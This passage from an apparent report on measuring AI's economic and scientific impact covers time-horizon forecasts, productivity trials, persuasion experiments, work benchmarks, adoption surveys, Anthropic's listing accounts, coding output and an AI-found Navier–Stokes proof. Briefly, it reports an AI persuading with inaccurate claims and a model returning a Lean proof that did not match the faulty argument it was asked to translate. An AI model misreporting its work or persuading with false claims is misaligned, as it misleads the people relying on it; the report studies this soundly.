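It is unclear how much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from faster growth in inputs such as spending and training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

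### What an extrapolation assumes

Projections of the time horizon depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. It would get there in January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in June 2027 with 131 days, and in January 2028 with 196 days. Starting from 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, would add almost one more doubling.

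Any such date assumes that the inputs will keep growing at a similar rate. A company cannot multiply its spending by 2.4 every year unless revenue or investment keeps pace, and chips and electricity may run short before money does. Reinforcement learning may also have given a temporary boost, because developers could expand it much faster than their budgets while it used a small share of total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown in its data, but growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so the data cannot show when a slowdown will come.

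Extrapolation also assumes that a doubling of task length means the same thing at every length. Fithian's results show that this assumption failed between 2 and 30 minutes, and there is little reason to expect it to hold between a day and several months. People rarely spend months working alone on a task with a fixed goal and no need to consult anyone. METR would also struggle to time enough people on tasks that long.

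Finally, the forecaster has to choose tasks and a success rate that suit the question. A trend in coding tasks is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment, and a 50% horizon is little help in predicting when a company can stop checking an agent's work. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at very different speeds in real research, although METR found similar trends for both on its own tasks.

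## Experiments that compare or combine AI with people

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model does on its own. An employer usually needs to know how much people's results change when they have the model. The two can be very different because a person may ask the wrong question, reject good advice, accept bad advice or already know the answer.

### What random assignment adds

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is misleading, because those who choose to use it may be more skilled or have work that suits it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which people get AI, or which tasks they can use it on, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. The difference between the groups' average results is an estimate of AI's effect.

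Chance still affects the result, especially in small trials, so researchers report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, they can't tell from the trial whether AI helped, harmed or made no difference.

A simple calculation shows why a benchmark score is not enough. Suppose someone tries AI first, spends r hours checking the result, and does the whole job in H hours if the result is unusable. If AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

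T = r + (1 − p) × H

Suppose a person checks AI's work and does the job themselves if AI has failed. This saves time on average only if p, the chance that AI succeeds, is greater than r/H, where r is the time spent checking and H is the time the person would take without AI. For a two-hour job with half an hour of checking, AI has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. A benchmark can estimate p, but r depends on the person and on how hard the errors are to spot. A trial captures both, as well as things the formula leaves out, such as time spent writing instructions.

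### Felt and measured speed in programming

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known trial, studied 16 programmers on 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

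The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and fewer than half the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time 96 engineers spent on a complex assigned task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

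METR, which ran the 2025 trial, started a larger one that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the original one:

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

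Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If this developer also had a task that took 2 hours either way and submitted only that one, the trial would show no effect, even though AI would have cut the total for both tasks from 22 hours to 4.

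An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. TFD estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Leaving out more such tasks would lower the average.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The slowdown is therefore best treated as a finding about early-2025 tools in one demanding setting. The second trial gave no new reason to trust developers' own estimates, which METR still considers potentially quite unreliable.

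### Consultants with GPT-4

In office work, too, the effect depends on the task. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to a random subset of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On another task, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. An average over all office work would not show this difference, and workers cannot always tell in advance whether AI will help with a task.

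### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models outperform experts on several written tests of biology, which has raised concern that the models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

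The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. With only nine successes, the trial could not determine whether AI raised or lowered the success rate.

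Other outcomes suggested a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, the task people most often completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

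Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is the opposite of what the programming trial might suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. So people do not always overrate AI, but how helpful it seems is a poor guide to its effect.

### Persuasion

In the persuasion experiments, AI replaced the human expert instead of assisting one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

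| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

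Speed and volume explain much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, more claims were associated with more persuasion, about as strongly for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell the two apart.

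The fourth experiment compared AI with people doing a version of their job. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence is well supported, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The headline claim that AI was over three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The format also favoured the AI, because the conversations were typed and the canvassers usually raise money by talking.

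Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. The experiments did not test repeated conversations.

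### Experts judge finished work

Comparing finished work by AI and people is quicker than running a trial, because researchers need to collect the human work only once. Two such comparisons have given very different impressions of how close AI is to replacing professionals.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI results and chose the better one. The graders could sometimes guess which result was the AI's, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

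When GDPval launched in autumn 2025, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) has run newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks, but it ranks models against each other rather than against professionals, so its results can't be added to this series.

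Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected complete freelance projects for the *Remote Labor Index*, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. They know which version is the human one, and that could count against the AI.

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects acceptably, while the best agent in October 2025 completed six. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score would be about 12% to 21%.

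Some of the rise comes from a better setup. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised its drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Graders of the Remote Labor Index agree with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Because nearly all Remote Labor Index projects fail, agreement this high could arise by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree on 94% of them.

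### Why the two scores differ

The gap remains when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed 2.5% of the freelance projects.

Much of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the kind of work they test. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files, and its instructions contain all the necessary context. The Remote Labor Index has much more animation, product design, architecture and audio, which require agents to operate specialised software and check their work by eye or ear. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

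The standards also differ. A GDPval expert picks the better of two results, which may still need corrections, whereas a freelance project fails if one essential file is missing. Scale Labs reported that 45.6% of earlier agents' failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length may not explain their failures, and METR's time-horizon method does not fit this kind of work. A model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

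If checking takes an hour, the earlier formula implies that a 47.6% success rate would cut an employer's time on a seven-hour task to about 4.7 hours on average. A 15.8% success rate would cut an 11.5-hour project only to 10.7 hours. Both figures assume that the checker catches every bad result and can reuse none of it. GDPval is therefore the better guide to AI as an assistant on well-defined desk work, while the Remote Labor Index is the better guide to whether a client could hire an AI instead of a freelancer.

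Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index shows whether AI could take over a whole occupation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. GDPval excludes work that requires talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires contact with the client.

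### Which findings outlast the models

The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. By December 2026, the models in it were at least 15 months old, enough time for METR's time horizon to double almost four times at the recent rate. Lawmakers who wait for such trials get evidence about models that most customers no longer use.

When a trial finds that AI outperforms people, a better model will usually do so too. The persuasion results should therefore hold for newer models in the same setting, unless developers train them to refuse or audiences learn to resist. A finding of no benefit is less likely to last, because a newer model may help. The 19% slowdown and the biology trial's main result therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026, and the biology result was inconclusive even for the models tested.

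Findings about people stay valid longer than findings about particular models. Programmers misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points, and a newer model would not make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it. The size of the error may change, but company surveys that ask staff how much time AI saves them remain weak evidence. Changes of opinion also fade after a conversation, probably more because of human memory and attention than because of the particular model.

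GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are easier to keep current because researchers can give each new model the same tasks, but both still need human graders. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older agents scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders.

Trials of AI assistance are harder to run because they need a comparison group that works without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning tasks so that participants cannot withhold them. It could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

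## Records of use, revenue, jobs and output

Most evidence on AI's economic effects comes from surveys, company accounts, payrolls and programmers' logs. These records cover far more people than any trial, and some appear within weeks, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused a change because they lack random assignment.

### How many firms and people use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Firms had predicted the July figure fairly well. Around the turn of the year, their answers implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

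Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Under that wording, adoption had grown by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in a year (Federal Reserve (2026)), which implies a level of about 9.6%. If the two series were joined, adoption would appear to nearly double within weeks, mostly because the new question is broader.

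The second change followed an executive order that renamed the technology. Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next results, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the drop in "yes" answers is poor evidence that adoption stalled.

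Other surveys produce very different figures:

| What the survey counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms, according to their executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
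| Small firms from a Goldman Sachs training programme | August 2026 | 86% |

The first two rows come from the same Census data. Most firms are small, and large ones use AI more. If nine firms with 5 employees each do not use AI and one firm with 55 employees does, 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers are at a firm that uses it. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using AI by spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison calculated an average of 40.7% by early October.

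The 41% figure, from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), counts people instead of firms. Many employees use a chatbot at work without the knowledge of the person who fills in the company's survey. The 69% figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

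The highest figure comes from a self-selected group, the alumni of a business training programme. Even in that group, only 18% of the firms that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census series is the best of these sources for the trend in adoption across the economy, though its figures are not comparable across a change in the survey's wording.

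Counts of individual users are larger still but less informative. In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. That total counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

### Revenue and investment

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but until recently most revenue figures for AI developers came from executives or unnamed sources. Many were "annualised", which usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. Anthropic had to publish accounts when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a listing filing, but not of accounts for part of a year.

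The figures up to June 2026 are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, and the third-quarter figures are from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Yes |
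| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Yes |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | No |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | No |

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with more than half of it coming in the third quarter. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives an annualised figure of $68 billion, about twice the nine-month total. Revenue in the same nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

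Most of the company's $104 billion net loss over nine months is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Headlines about the loss are therefore misleading, and the operating result is a better guide to the business. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss again in the third.

Anthropic has many large customers, but its revenue has been concentrated. More than half of the Fortune 500 each accounted for at least $100,000 of that revenue over 12 months, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That threshold is low, since 250 companies paying the minimum would contribute only $25 million. In 2025, nearly a quarter of revenue came from two customers, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according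 to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

Anthropic's spending plans depend on continued growth. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can probably pay the first year's bills even if growth slows.

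Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Six technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet, invested another $26 billion privately. These companies make or rent out the kind of hardware Anthropic needs, so some of their money may return to them as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of demand for AI than payments from ordinary customers.

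### From code to finished software

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI but not what they produce with it. Software has the most detailed records of output, because programmers log nearly every step on sites such as GitHub. They save each set of changes as a commit and submit finished work as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the project. They occasionally package the project as a release for users.

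*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these steps. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Both had been similarly active over the 12 weeks before the week in which they were matched. If an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 28 while the match stayed at 10, the estimated effect would be 180%.

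That was in fact the average effect on commits for developers using three generations of tools together. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, accounted for a rise of about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought it to 140%, and agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
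|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. A simplified version of such a production process, with equal weights, is

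Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort at the next stage and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Further gains require more human effort or AI that can take over the later stages.

Users have gained even less than the release figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell directly to other businesses, where the benefits could be larger.

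In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from before and after the order. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

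AI did not necessarily cause all of that. Developers adopted it at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If an adopter's output rises by 30% while coworkers' output rises by 10%, they attribute only the difference to AI. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. This assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their coworkers'. Output had been flat before adoption, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. Simpler estimates of the average effect ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and one was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

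The engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older parts. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown among experienced programmers on large, mature projects.

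Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm turned to automated reviewers:

- **Any human review:** fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%.
- **Human review with a written comment:** fell from 39% to 21%.
- **Automated AI review:** rose from 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. However, this measure would miss slow damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. The company also took ten months to reach the target, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

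Some open-source AI projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors who ran many agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The evidence is weaker for other contributors. Their AI-written code usually got less review, but the difference disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor.

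Estimates for all programmers, including those who hardly use AI, are much lower. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and had raised programmers' online code contributions by 3.6%. Their data stop at the end of 2024, before most developers had capable agents, so the effect is probably larger now.

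### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI lets experienced staff produce more, employers may hire fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and software development and customer service ranked high.

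After late 2022, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that of people the same age in less exposed ones. The gap was 13% in the first version of the study and 19% in an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. A 19% gap would appear, for example, if employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and rose by 11% in the others.

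To identify AI's effect, the Stanford team compared occupations within the same firm and month. A company cutting all its staff by a tenth because of poor sales would not affect the comparison, but anything other than AI that hit AI-exposed occupations harder would. For example, technology companies hired unusually large numbers of programmers in 2021 and 2022, and then interest rates rose sharply. A company that stopped hiring programmers for these reasons but kept hiring sales staff would look as if it were replacing programmers with AI.

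Remote work is another possible explanation. Most exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners learn a lot from experienced colleagues nearby. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates got more feedback on their code. If training beginners is harder when teams work apart, employers have a reason to prefer experienced staff even without AI.

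The timing only partly fits the remote-work explanation. Remote work took off in 2020, more than two years before the employment gap appeared, although the hiring boom could have hidden its effect. Remote work in the US has been fairly stable since 2023, while the gap has kept growing. The Stanford team also found the gap among jobs that are hard to do remotely. This is evidence against remote work being the whole cause, but few such jobs are highly exposed to AI, so the check is probably not very precise. A stronger test would compare jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

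A large Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. They found no significant change in either measure and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%.

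The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard's main results concern the average worker in an exposed occupation, while the Stanford team found the gap among the youngest workers. Danish workers and employers also differ from American ones, and the Danish data end before agents became common. Given how the gap for young Americans has grown, AI probably explains part of it, but no study has yet convincingly separated AI's effect from other causes.

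In surveys, most managers report no effect on jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni whose firms used AI, 84% reported no change in staff numbers, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. A manager who hires fewer graduates than planned may report no change, so these surveys could miss what the payroll data show.

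### Profits and national productivity

AI's effect on profits is similarly hard to find. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes, no higher than before. The survey is weak evidence about AI's benefits to the economy as a whole. If competing firms all become more efficient and cut prices, customers gain and profits may stay the same. McKinsey also relies on managers' estimates, and few companies can calculate what they would have earned without AI.

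National statistics do not rely on self-reports. Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces divided by the hours people work. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that US labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He argued that the gains from AI had begun to appear.

A rough calculation suggests that AI was not the main reason US productivity growth accelerated in 2025. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used workers' reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI had raised US productivity by up to 1.3% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, or a third of the acceleration in 2025. The estimate may be too high, because the programming trials showed that people can badly misjudge the time they save. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues'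 survey expected a similar gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and a 0.7% cut in jobs.

One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is raising output. US productivity jumped in 2020 partly because lockdowns removed many low-paid jobs from the average, and it fell in 2022. Statisticians also revise their estimates of output and hours for years afterwards. Nobody can observe what US growth would have been without AI, and because AI reached the whole country at about the same time, there is no unaffected part to compare with the rest.

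The full effects may also take much longer to appear. Firms that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s gained most after reorganising their work, training staff and moving decisions closer to the people doing the job. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve. During the reorganisation, staff spend paid hours building new ways of working. The statistics include those hours but not the value of what the staff build, so measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it. If AI follows the same pattern, the figures for 2026 will understate its benefits, but they would also be low if those benefits never came.

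## Reported discoveries in mathematics, science and software

Productivity statistics may take years to show AI's effects, but reports of individual discoveries appear within days, usually from the company that built the model. Since September 2026 they have included solutions to two of the best-known problems in mathematics. Five questions help in judging such a report:

1. **Who posed the problem?** A company can choose problems that suit its model, but it can't do that with a problem that outsiders published years earlier.
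2. **What did the model start with?** Hints, earlier papers or unpublished data may contain much of the answer.
3. **How many attempts did it take?** The count should include failures on other problems.
4. **Who checked the result?**
5. **Does it matter to the field?**

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

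∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. It asked for a proof that motion which starts smoothly always stays smooth, or for an example that breaks down. The proof must work without an outside force, but the example may include a smooth one.

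According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, AI agents found an example in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex shrinks and stretches while its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Its energy stays finite because the fast region becomes so small. In a simplified round region of width r, energy is roughly proportional to r³ times the speed squared. If the speed grows as 1/r, the energy is proportional to r and falls towards zero as the region shrinks.

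OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set agents running an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, with a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

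The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost $5.2 million at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents also benefited from human groundwork. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this approach with AI tools for about a year. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force.

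Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the drafts and got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach.

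On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported it.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

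Confidence in OpenAI's proof rests mainly on Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the proof.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that the statement is the real problem and, if they want to rely on the written paper, that the code matches it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted code that did not match the written argument.

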